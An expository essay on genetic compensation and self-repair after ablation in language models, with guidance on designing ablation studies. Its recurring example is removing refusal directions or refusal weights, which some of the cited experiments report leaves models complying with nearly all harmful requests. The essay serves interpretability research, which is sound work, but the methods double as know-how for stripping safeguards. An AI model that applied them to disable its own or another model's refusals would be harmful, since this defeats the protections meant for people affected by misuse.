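Scores on MMLU hardly change when experimenters remove a model's refusal direction. The simplest explanation is that the direction contributes nothing to those answers, but other components may instead be making up for its loss. Geneticists face the same ambiguity when a knockout animal looks normal, and in some cases they have traced how the animal compensates.

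### Spare genes and compensating genes

Two genes are redundant if either can do the other's job. Zebrafish have many such pairs because the whole genome doubled in one of their ancestors, but one gene doesn't always make up for the loss of the other. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes the pair *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*, whose proteins both occur in skeletal and heart muscle. Fish without a working *smyd1b* develop muscle disease. They recover if researchers make them produce extra *smyd1a*, but they don't increase *smyd1a* activity on their own.

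In compensation, by contrast, the organism responds to the loss of one gene by raising the activity of another. According to *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017), the first report of such a response to a knockout came from work on yeast in 1969.

Compensation became a more pressing subject when researchers compared two ways of disabling a gene. A knockout damages the gene, while a knockdown leaves it intact and reduces the amount of protein that cells make from it. In zebrafish, knockdowns often do more harm than knockouts, although one would expect knockouts to do at least as much. Many geneticists suspected that the substances used for knockdowns were toxic or also affected other genes, which would mean that the extra harm didn't come from reducing the intended protein.

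Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied this with *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels. They knocked the gene down by injecting embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks a gene's messenger RNA (the copy from which cells make protein). This reduced the protein by about 80% and caused severe blood vessel defects. They knocked the gene out with a small deletion that ruined the protein. These mutants grew into fertile adults, and fewer than 5% had even occasional brain haemorrhages.

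To check for off-target effects, the team injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each had one working copy of *egfl7*. A quarter of such offspring have no working copy. If the morpholino harmed embryos by acting on something other than *egfl7*, about 8 of the 32 affected embryos in one experiment should have been mutants, but only 3 were. At half the dose, only 1 of the 42 affected embryos was a mutant. The morpholino therefore did most of its damage by suppressing *egfl7*, and the mutants were somehow compensating for the gene's loss.

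The team then compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly. It shares an important region with the missing protein and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Knockdown embryos didn't make more of it, but when the researchers gave them RNA for Emilin proteins, many did not develop the circulation defects. This is good evidence that Emilin proteins at least partly replace the missing one.

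### What triggers the response

In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found that the fish respond to the faulty messenger RNA that the damaged gene still produces, rather than to the missing protein. Cells recognize and destroy this RNA, and its destruction raises the activity of genes with similar sequences. The response continued when the team gave *egfl7* mutants normal *egfl7* RNA, from which they could make the missing protein. In three other mutants, the response stopped when the team disabled a protein that cells need to destroy faulty RNA. Injecting unstable RNA into normal embryos started the response.

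If this is right, a gene that produces no RNA should cause no such response. El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted the whole *egfl7* gene, and these fish had a weaker Emilin response and pronounced blood vessel defects. Knockout fish that still make *egfl7* RNA also lack the protein but look nearly normal. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a similar contrast for the worm gene *unc-89*. Three mutants that destroy their faulty RNA look normal, while worms with a large deletion grow poorly and can't produce viable lines.

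A knockout without visible effects therefore shows only that the organism can manage without the gene after that particular mutation, not that the gene normally does nothing. Some of the 11.3% of mouse knockouts with no detected effect may be compensated in this way, because deleting a piece near the start of a gene can leave it producing faulty RNA. The response can also vary with age. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* cites work in which older mutant fish showed the response but younger mutants of the same kind did not.

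### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Ablating a component changes the residual stream that later components receive, so their outputs change. Self-repair occurs when some of these changes restore part of the lost behaviour. Ablation leaves the model's other weights unchanged, so the model can't compensate by making more of a component.

The best-known example of compensation comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified three attention heads that supply the name and eight backup heads that contribute more when those three are removed. The same year, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers of the Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

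The backup heads in GPT-2 compensate well when the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Removing the three main heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, which lowers the odds from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

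Rescaling can compensate for a knockout even without a backup component. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so rescaling enlarges whatever remains. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of that increase.

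### Every ablation as a dose

Researchers disagree about whether self-repair has a single mechanism. Rushing and Nanda (2024) concluded from the most systematic study at the time that it is noisy and unlikely to have one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does.

In one experiment, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they had for the partner statement cut the margin for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

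Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core neurons by controlled amounts, which they call doses:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter gives the neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its normal value on the partner minus its normal value on the original. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1, which reverses the neuron's signal.

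Many ablation studies set the neuron to 0. In this example, that gives a dose of −2, so the neuron's signal is reversed and twice its normal strength. Other studies replace the neuron's value with its average over many prompts, which is gentler but uneven. If the average is 4, the pair above gets a dose of 0, but a pair with activations of 5 and 4 gets −1, a complete reversal. In the experiments, this method produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Both methods therefore give each prompt a different dose, usually without the experimenter knowing it.

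To see how later components responded, Ahmad and colleagues swapped each one's activation for its value on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin fell. They did this at every dose, taking both values from the altered model. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. For doses between 1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

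E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ measures how the component responds to them. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive γ a relay and one with a negative γ a counterweight. The table applies their fitted values to three neurons in the Mistral model.

| Neuron | Own | γ | Intact model (λ = 1) | Core signal removed (λ = 0) | Core signal reversed (λ = −1) |
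|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that opposes the verdict | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
| Counterweight that looks inactive | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |
| Relay | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 | +0.028 |

The first neuron lowers the margin by 0.791 in the intact model, but by only 0.393 once the core signal is removed. The margin therefore ends up about 0.4 higher than if the neuron had kept opposing the verdict at full strength. In an ordinary ablation study, this would count as repair, although no backup component has become active. The neuron already opposed the core in the intact model, and it lost the part of that effect that depended on the core's signal.

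On this account, the second neuron's support for the verdict and its opposition to the core nearly cancelled out in the intact model. It looks like a dormant backup because it contributes almost nothing until the core fails, but it was active all along. The law therefore covers some backups as well as opponents, but it describes a gradual response, whereas earlier researchers often imagined that backups switched on all at once.

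### How far the dose law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, and 68 responded reliably to the core neurons, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The pretrained versions of the models showed the same kind of compensation, so it doesn't come from training them as assistants.

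The figure of 68 counts components whose slope differed reliably from zero, even if their responses didn't follow a straight line exactly. A slightly curved line fitted the intermediate doses better. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law fails, so it wouldn't predict the effect of the zero ablation in the example above. The experimenters chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and the proportion of counterweights might differ among other components.

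The experimenters repeated the test on the name-completion task in GPT-2. The core heads could influence ten later heads in the known circuit, and seven of these followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five of the documented backups. An eighth head had a curved response because it received the core's signal largely through another head. When they controlled that other head too, the response became nearly straight.

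These results are strong evidence that much apparent self-repair in the two tasks is a gradual response by components that were already active, but they don't establish a single mechanism for all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components might truly switch on after an ablation, and that rescaling matters when experimenters delete a component outright. They tested true/false verdicts and a GPT-2 circuit, and left refusal to future work.

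If the same scale applies to refusal directions, removing one is a large dose. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average activation had 10 units along the refusal direction on harmful requests and 5 on harmless ones, and removal set both to 0. The midpoint is 7.5, so the dose is 2 × 7.5 / (5 − 10) = −3. Setting the component to 5, its average on harmless requests, would give a dose of −1. The numbers are invented, but they show why we can't assume that components responding to a refusal direction would stay within the range where the law holds.

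### Removing the main components first

Experimenters can't rely on the intact model to find backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if experimenters examine each component separately before removing any. This result applies to any method that scores weights one at a time, including the pruning methods used to study refusal.

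Their alternative, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set of main components that the experimenter already knows. It measures the effect of removing each other component twice, first in the intact model and then with the main components gone:

score = effect after the main components are removed − effect in the intact model

Suppose removing a head changes the model's output by 0.01 when the model is intact and by 0.30 when the main heads have already been removed. The head's score is the difference, 0.29, which suggests that it is a backup. A head whose removal changes the output by 0.40 in both cases scores zero, however important it is. The experimenter measures the effect over all of the model's next-word probabilities, so there is no need to specify the right answer.

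Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2, mixed with 133 other heads. They reported the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Effect of removing each head after the main heads are gone | 0.76 |
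| Difference between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |

Even with an AUC of 0.94, about eight of the other heads rank above a backup on average. But the method seems to identify backups for a particular set of heads, because the AUC fell to about 0.40 when the experimenters first removed three different heads whose removal caused similar damage. They also tested the eight top-ranked heads by removing the main heads and holding these eight at their original outputs, so that they couldn't compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90. When they held eight random heads instead, it fell by a further 0.27, though this result varied widely.

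The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also did better than random choices in all eight other models tested, but in three of them, simply taking the next heads known to perform the same kind of task worked at least as well.

Conditional co-ablation would probably miss the first Mistral neuron in the earlier table. The method detects components whose effect grows after the main components are removed, but this neuron's effect shrinks from 0.791 to 0.393. That reduction still helps preserve the verdict, because the neuron's effect worked against it. Finding every source of compensation would require tracking both the size of each component's effect and whether it supports or opposes the behaviour.

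### Is refusal redundant across layers?

In an informal replication posted on a forum, one experimenter looked for redundancy in how Llama 3.1 8B refuses. The first test repeated Arditi and colleagues' method by removing one layer's refusal direction throughout the network. The second removed each layer's own refusal direction from that layer. The third repeated the second but skipped the layer whose direction had the strongest effect.

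After the three edits, the model appeared to comply with 97, 97 and 98 of 100 harmful requests, respectively. The experimenter concluded that several layers carry refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary. A finer measure, based on the probability of refusal words, showed that removing the single direction throughout the network pushed the model further from refusing than either of the other edits did.

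However, leaving one layer unedited is a weak test of redundancy, because whatever that layer writes is still in the residual stream when the next layer is edited. If the two layers' directions are similar, the next edit removes most of the signal. The result would then look the same whether several layers could produce refusal independently or one layer produced a signal that the others passed on. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could prevent one layer from writing the signal and check whether other layers write more of it.

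The study also covered only one model and didn't test its general abilities. It counted refusals by searching for keywords, which wrongly flagged some responses as refusals. Nearly every response was compliant in all three tests, so the compliance rates couldn't reveal differences between the tests.

If two components can fully replace each other, removing either one should have little effect, as with the main heads in GPT-2. But removing a single refusal direction usually stops most refusals, which suggests that the other routes to refusal usually make up for little of the loss.

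Compensation may also be limited because experimenters usually remove the refusal direction at every layer. Later components then can't restore refusal by writing the same signal again, and would have to use a different direction. A model might therefore compensate more after losing one attention head than after losing a direction throughout the network, even if both normally contribute to refusal.

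### How compensation distorts a knockout's results

Compensation can make a localized behaviour look distributed. GPT-2's three main heads normally supply much of the evidence for the right name, but removing them lowers the margin by only 11%. An experimenter who didn't know about the backup heads could reasonably conclude that the behaviour depends on many other heads, each contributing a little. This would be misleading about the intact model, although it is true of the model after the knockout.

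Compensation can also make a pleiotropic component look specific. Suppose a component contributes 10 points each to a model's scores on a refusal test and an honesty test. After its removal, other components recover 1 point of refusal and 9 points of honesty. The experimenter sees refusal fall by 9 points and honesty by 1, and wrongly concludes that the component mainly serves refusal.

Compensation matters for interpreting the small side effects of removing the refusal direction. If MMLU scores stay the same, someone can remove the direction without losing performance on MMLU, which may be all we need to know to judge how easily people could misuse the model. But unchanged scores don't show whether the direction contributed to those answers before its removal, because other components may have compensated for its loss. A large drop in refusal is more informative, because it shows that any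 compensation wasn't enough to preserve the behaviour.

Compensation can also create side effects. *Partial sequence identity in a 25-nucleotide long element* notes that the response to faulty RNA sometimes makes an animal's condition worse, depending on which other genes it affects. Similarly, a model component that changes its output after an ablation may preserve one behaviour and disturb another. The experimenter would then attribute the disturbance to the removed component, even though the model's response to the removal caused it.

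## How to design an ablation study that separates the possibilities

A single ablation can't show whether a side effect is horizontal, vertical or spurious, or whether compensation has hidden one, but several related ablations of the same model often can. Geneticists have a version of nearly every test this requires, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) already compares removing an attention head to a genetic knockout.

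Suppose an experimenter has found several components that affect refusal in a chat model and wants to know what else they do.

### Deciding what to measure

Before removing anything, the experimenter should choose a behaviour panel, a fixed set of behaviours to measure after every ablation, like the mouse consortium's fixed series of tests. Otherwise they can keep adding tests until they find a side effect, or stop before they find one.

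Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They added directions to activations instead of removing components, but their design would suit a knockout study equally well. They fixed the list of behaviours in advance and kept behaviours on it even when they couldn't change them directly. A side effect can appear only where the behaviour can occur, so they used six kinds of prompt, including coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful requests. Another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours. A second judge from a different model family rescored a sample, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.

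The test panel for a refusal ablation needs to cover related behaviours as well as general abilities. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal changed nearly every other safety measure, and most consistently made models more sycophantic. The one exception was GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Anyone who tested only GPQA would have concluded that suppressing refusal had no side effects.

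The experimenter also has to decide how large a change counts. Here the margin will be 4 percentage points.

Studies should also define terms such as "localized" in advance. Orgad and colleagues decided that a behaviour would count as localized if they could reproduce nearly the full effect of an ablation within consecutive layers making up no more than a quarter of the model. In each of three models, 11% to 16% of the layers were enough for refusal, but they found no such set of layers for harmful writing.

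### Choosing components on one dataset and testing them on another

Searching through many components will tend to turn up some that look important by chance. Suppose an experimenter removes 1,000 irrelevant components one at a time and measures refusal on 100 prompts each time, and the true refusal rate is always 50%. The lowest of the 1,000 measured rates would typically be about 34%. If the experimenter then removed that component again and tested the model on new prompts, the rate would return to about 50%. Geneticists who screen large numbers of mutants retest the promising ones in new animals for the same reason.

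Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used this kind of split to study how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. The model first answered a question such as "Is chess a sport?", with the answer fixed at either yes or no, and then answered a different question about chess. The difference between the two conditions measured the influence of the first answer. Armstrong used half of the topics to find a direction that carried this influence, then removed that direction while testing the other half. In 19 models trained to follow instructions, at most 15% of the influence remained. Armstrong ran the procedure three times with different topics.

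Orgad and colleagues ranked weights using about 400 harmful requests, chose their cut-offs using another 100, and tested the pruned models on requests from a separate dataset. Testing on new data guards against choices that happened to work only on the requests used to make them, but it doesn't correct the bias that comes from protecting shared weights during the search.

### Control edits

The experimenter needs control edits to tell whether an effect comes from the chosen component or from editing the model at all. The simplest control is to remove a random direction or a random set of weights. In Ong and colleagues' study, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that random directions caused no systematic change in abstention,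 but this result comes from a single run.

One random edit isn't enough of a control. Nguyen and colleagues removed ten random directions from each of five models, and in four of the models, removing the refusal direction affected the recognition gap more than removing any random one did. This is good evidence, but with only ten controls, a refusal direction no different from a random one would still have the largest effect in a given model about 9% of the time. Lowering that to 5% would take 19 random directions.

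Comparing the raw scores also helps. In the fifth model, the larger Qwen, both kinds of edit closed the gap between ordinary and prefilled answers, but in different ways.

| Edit to the larger Qwen model | Ordinary answers it said it meant | Prefilled answers it said it meant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 42.1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| Random direction removed | 84.8% | 87.6% |

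After the random edit, the model described nearly every answer as intentional, whether it was its own or prefilled. Removing the refusal direction made it describe fewer of its own answers and more of the prefilled ones as intentional. An experimenter who looked only at the gap between the rates for own and prefilled answers would have treated the two edits as equivalent.

Removing a random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes little. A fairer control changes the model by the same amount as the edit of interest. Orgad and colleagues used size-matched random weights for this purpose.

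The most demanding control is to use the same technique on an unrelated behaviour, as a geneticist might disable a gene for coat colour. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes tests in which the experimenters also removed directions for sentiment and formality. These directions carry real information, so removing them should disturb a model more than removing a random direction. If removing the formality direction lowers truthfulness as much as removing the refusal direction, we learn little about refusal from the loss of truthfulness.

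### The table of effects

The experimenter can now fill in the grid of components and behaviours. Each entry E*ᵢⱼ* is the score on behaviour *j* in the original model minus the score after removing component *i*, so a positive entry is a loss. Suppose the results for two components are:

| Component removed | Refusal | Harm recognition | Arithmetic | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
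| B | 40 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

With a margin of 4 points, A has no off-target effects and B has three.

A count ignores the size of the effects, so the experimenter should also measure how concentrated they are. One way is to calculate the effective number of behaviours in a row:

N = (sum of the absolute effects)² / (sum of the squared effects)

N is 1 if the component affects only one behaviour and 4 if it affects all four equally. It is 86² / 6,414, or about 1.2, for A and 80² / 2,250, or about 2.8, for B. The same formula applied to a column gives the effective number of components that a behaviour depends on, which measures how localized the behaviour is. This works only if the table includes every component tested, not just those that had an effect.

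Small measurement errors can inflate N. Suppose removing a component lowers refusal by 80 points and affects nothing else, but measurement error adds an apparent effect of 2 points on each of 50 other behaviours. N then rises from 1 to 4.9. Ong and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every entry that isn't statistically significant to zero.

They found that between a third and a half of the possible side effects were significant. In the smaller Gemma model, a direction for taking initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while one for detecting harmful intent affected 9. But most of the variation in their table followed a few patterns. A measure similar to N, applied to the whole table, gave fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after they shuffled the entries. The main pattern was whether the model gave elaborate or terse answers, so many of the 36 effects may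 reflect a single change.

The experimenter has to measure each side effect directly, because the effect of changing behaviour A on behaviour B poorly predicts the effect of changing B on A. Pushing the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but pushing it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

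The angle between two directions isn't a reliable substitute for measuring side effects either. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a direction's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal. However, Li and colleagues found a strong relationship in five of six models, so the angle may be informative for some models and traits, but an experimenter can't know which without measuring the effects.

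### Varying the dose, the method and the model

Geneticists can study the partial loss of a gene in heterozygotes, which have one working copy. Similarly, an experimenter can weaken a model's component by degrees. Ong and colleagues tested five strengths of each edit, all within the range where the model still wrote coherent text, and measured how steeply each behaviour changed. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes an experiment in which a weak edit left most refusals in place, a stronger one eliminated them, and the strongest made the text less coherent. A side effect that grows steadily as refusal declines is better evidence of a connection between the two than one that appears only at the highest strength, which is probably general damage.

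Varying the dose also makes components easier to compare. If removing component A lowers refusal by 80 points and removing component B lowers it by 40, the experimenter should also weaken A until refusal falls by only 40. Complete removal isn't a neutral standard, because Ahmad and colleagues' dose law implies that setting a neuron to zero can reverse its signal.

The next check is to repeat the ablation with another method, as zebrafish researchers did when they compared knockouts with knockdowns. The experimenter might replace a component's output with its average instead of zero. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) used both methods to measure how three groups of attention heads affect one another in the name-completion task. The order of the three effects by size was the same with both methods, but the difference between the largest two was 0.75 with averages and 0.41 with zeros. We should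 therefore trust the order more than the sizes.

A third option is to replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt, but this tests something different. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that this method and zeroing had clearly different effects in all five cases tested. A study that uses both methods can't compare their results directly.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the study in several model families, as geneticists repeat a knockout in several strains. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether five models could tell when someone had inserted a concept into their activations. The experimenters removed each model's refusal direction, using the weakest edit that got past at least 30% of refusals. This improved detection in all five models, by 15 to 58 percentage points in the best of many settings, whereas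 removing a matched random direction mostly didn't help. The best-case figures exaggerate the typical gain, but the consistency across models makes it unlikely that the side effect is peculiar to one of them.

A replication can also use new material with the same model. Fafuła first tested 20 large companies, and had registered a plan to test 40 medium-sized ones only if the first group showed an effect. The edited Gemma model was more optimistic by 14.3 points in the first group and 11.1 in the second, and the edited Qwen model by 5.7 and 8.2. A replication can also change the instructions. In one of Armstrong's Qwen models, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model's attention heads used the direction.

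### Restoring what was removed

Geneticists often confirm a knockout with a rescue, in which they give the animal a working copy of the gene and check whether the trait returns. A rescue can expose spurious pleiotropy. In flies with the larger *claret* deletions, restoring *claret* alone should correct the eye colour but not the chromosome defects, which come from losing the neighbouring gene.

If an experimenter restores every weight removed from a model, the result should be identical to the original. Checking this would reveal an accidental difference, such as the outdated formatting file in Fafuła's first run.

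A partial rescue is more informative. The experimenter keeps the component disabled but restores its normal signal in one later layer, or at certain positions in the text. If restoring the signal in the same place brings back both refusal and truthfulness, they probably depend on a common route. If each recovers only when the signal is restored in a different place, the component probably affects them through different routes.

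A failed rescue doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared two ways of measuring each attention head's importance in GPT-2's name-completion task. They either disrupted the head while the model read a normal prompt, or restored its normal output while the model read a prompt with different names and no repetition. Disrupting one of the main heads reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.29 points, but restoring it increased the margin by 2.58. When heads that detect repeated names were disrupted, performance fell, but restoring them had almost no effect because the other heads they work with had nothing to act on.

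The two rankings of heads agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996) in a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word. In other tasks and models, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. A rescue experiment should therefore start with pairs of nearly identical prompts, although such pairs can hide components that respond to what the prompts share.

### Removing a component only in some places

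A conditional knockout disables a gene in one tissue or at one stage of life. Guo and colleagues used the same idea when they blocked myostatin's signal in muscle and fat separately. In a language model, the experimenter can similarly remove a component only on some inputs or at some positions in the text.

Whether an ablation includes the first token of a text can matter a great deal. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token, and its activations can be extremely large. In Armstrong's study, removing the direction at every position in the largest Gemma model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 1,440%. Leaving the first token alone reduced the increase to 10%.

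Nearly all of the damage in that model was therefore spurious. Across the 19 instruction-trained models, the narrower edit still removed at least 86% of the influence Armstrong wanted to remove, and it raised perplexity by at most 1.3% in 18 of them. Some side effects remained, as two Qwen models also answered questions differently when there was no earlier answer to influence them.

*SteeringSafety* predicts that removing a refusal direction only at the tokens just after the instruction would have narrower effects than removing it at every position. The restricted edit might also suppress refusal less, particularly in long answers, where the model may continue to use the direction as it writes.

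### Removing two components together

If two components can each produce refusal, removing either one alone will have little effect. Geneticists find redundant genes by disabling both. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, which *Genetic interaction networks* defines as a case where an organism can survive the loss of either gene but not of both.

The interaction between two components, C and D, is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects:

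interaction = E(C and D) − E(C) − E(D)

Suppose removing either component costs 5 points of refusal and removing both costs 70. The interaction is 70 − 5 − 5 = 60, which points to redundancy. (Geneticists usually call this a negative interaction, because they measure how healthy the organism is and not how much it has lost.)

Gong and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2's three main name heads and eight backups. Removing these 11 heads one at a time lowered the margin by a total of 0.67, but removing them all together lowered it by 1.30. For 11 random heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the separate effects.

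If the interaction is close to zero, the components probably contribute independently. If it is negative, the second removal has less effect than expected, as when the first removal has already broken a pathway that both components belong to. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* describes a strict version of this pattern, in which the double mutant is identical to one of the single mutants.

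However, a negative interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the components form one pathway. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disrupting the 26 heads known to take part in name completion lowered GPT-2's margin by 4.75 points, while disrupting only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Disrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, an interaction of about −2.5. Once the 26 heads were disrupted, the others pushed the model towards the wrong name, so disrupting them too recovered some of the margin.

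The result also depends on how we expect independent effects to combine. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request, and removing either C or D lowers its refusal rate by 60 percentage points. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 120 points, which is impossible. If each removal instead leaves 40% of the remaining refusals, removing both should leave a refusal rate of 16%, a drop of 84 points. An observed drop of 84 points would mean no interaction under the multiplicative model but an interaction of −36 points under the additive one.

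Yeast geneticists usually multiply the effects of single knockouts on growth, and *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* reports that this predicts the growth of double knockouts adequately. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* explains that, by the same rule, a 20-fold and a 10-fold effect should combine into a 200-fold effect. But neither multiplication nor addition fits every gene. In *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk*, deleting one gene raised a protein's level by a constant amount in most double knockouts, while deleting another raised it by a constant 50%. The choice between the rules hardly matters when the separate effects are small. In the example where the single knockouts lose 5 points each and the double knockout loses 70, the interaction is 60 points by addition and 60.25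 by multiplication.

The experimenter should calculate interactions for the whole panel, since redundancy can hide pleiotropy as well as localization. If removing C or D alone doesn't affect the truthfulness score but removing both lowers it by 30 points, the pair serves truthfulness as well as refusal, which single removals wouldn't show.

Testing every pair is rarely practical, because 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs. Testing pairs of neurons may also reveal little. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that interactions among the most important neurons in two small chat models were noisy and formed no coherent pattern. Groups of components that already seem to do the same job are better candidates for testing.

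### Holding refusal fixed

In the invented example, removing B lowers refusal by 40 points and truthfulness by 15. The drop in truthfulness is vertical if it happens because the model refuses less, and horizontal if B affects truthfulness by another route. The experimenter can investigate this with a mediation test, which removes B again, keeps refusal from changing, and measures the effect on truthfulness. Zhang proposes the equivalent test in genetics, which compares the life spans of people with similar blood pressure.

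One way to separate the possibilities is to start every answer with the same neutral words, so that neither the original nor the edited model refuses. If truthfulness still falls by 15 points, the effect is horizontal, and if it no longer falls, the effect is vertical. If it falls by 5 points, about a third of the effect is horizontal.

Orgad and colleagues' experiments show why this is necessary. After they removed the weights for harmful writing from the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it refused to answer 91% of questions about whether a request was harmful, while the original model had refused none. If they had counted these refusals as errors, they would have concluded that the model could hardly recognize harm any more. But when they supplied the beginning of the answer, the model still recognized most of the harmful requests, so most of the apparent loss was vertical.

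The test depends on several assumptions:

- Holding refusal fixed must not affect truthfulness in some other way. Supplied words might make a model more confident, for example, and affect the edited model more than the original.
- Refusal must not interact with the component's other effects. If B affects truthfulness only when the model is close to refusing, the result will depend on the level at which the experimenter holds refusal.
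- The experimenter must hold the right thing fixed. Forcing a model to answer stops it from refusing but may leave the internal refusal signal active, and that signal could also affect truthfulness.

Analysing only the questions that both models answered could bias the estimate of B's effect. This subset leaves out every question that the original model didn't answer, so its questions may be unusually easy or harmless, and B's effect on them may differ from its effect on the rest.

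Mediation tests also have a more basic limit, because the residual stream carries information past every component and later layers combine it with the component's output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that an ordinary intervention on a component can therefore mix its own effect with its interactions with the rest of the model. A mediation result is better treated as an estimate than as an exact division of the effect.

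A useful check is to suppress refusal by a different method. If a side effect is purely vertical, methods that suppress refusal equally should produce the side effect to the same degree. Orgad and colleagues removed two sets of refusal weights from Qwen, an earlier team's larger set and their own smaller one.

| Weights removed from Qwen | Refusal of harmful requests | Harmful requests recognized | Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 |
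|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 5.0 |
| Larger set | 19% | 18% | 2.4 |
| Smaller set | 4% | 63% | 3.7 |

Ablating the larger set affected refusal less but damaged recognition and explanation much more, so at least some of that damage can't be a consequence of lost refusals. It could reflect horizontal pleiotropy or be spurious, and a spurious effect is quite plausible because the larger set contains far more weights.

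### Counting prompts and correcting for many tests

Suppose the experimenter gives 100 prompts to the original model and 100 different prompts to the edited one, and each succeeds about half the time. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 7 percentage points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so the experimenter would miss a true difference of 14 points about half the time, and smaller ones more often.

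The experimenter would need about 2,450 prompts for each model to detect a true difference of 4 points 80% of the time. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number considerably. If the edit turns correct answers into errors on 7% of the prompts and errors into correct answers on 3%, about 480 prompts would be enough. Geneticists can't make this kind of paired comparison, because the same mouse can't grow up both with and without a gene.

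These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Twenty prompts with 50 answers each provide less information than 1,000 different prompts. Each of Fafuła's models made 5,400 decisions, but each week's decisions all depended on the same market. Fafuła therefore treated the 18 weeks as the independent units, which gave wider and more accurate margins of error.

A large panel also produces false alarms. Ong and colleagues tested 52 directions in their smaller Gemma model, each against 66 other behaviours, which gave 3,432 possible side effects. Even if none had been real, about 170 would have appeared significant at the 0.05 level. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false results among those reported as significant. With 50 tests and a limit of 5%, the experimenter ranks the results by p-value (the probability of a result at least that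 extreme if there were no effect) and compares the smallest with 0.001, the next with 0.002, and so on up to 0.05. The experimenter then accepts the largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold, along with all the smaller ones.

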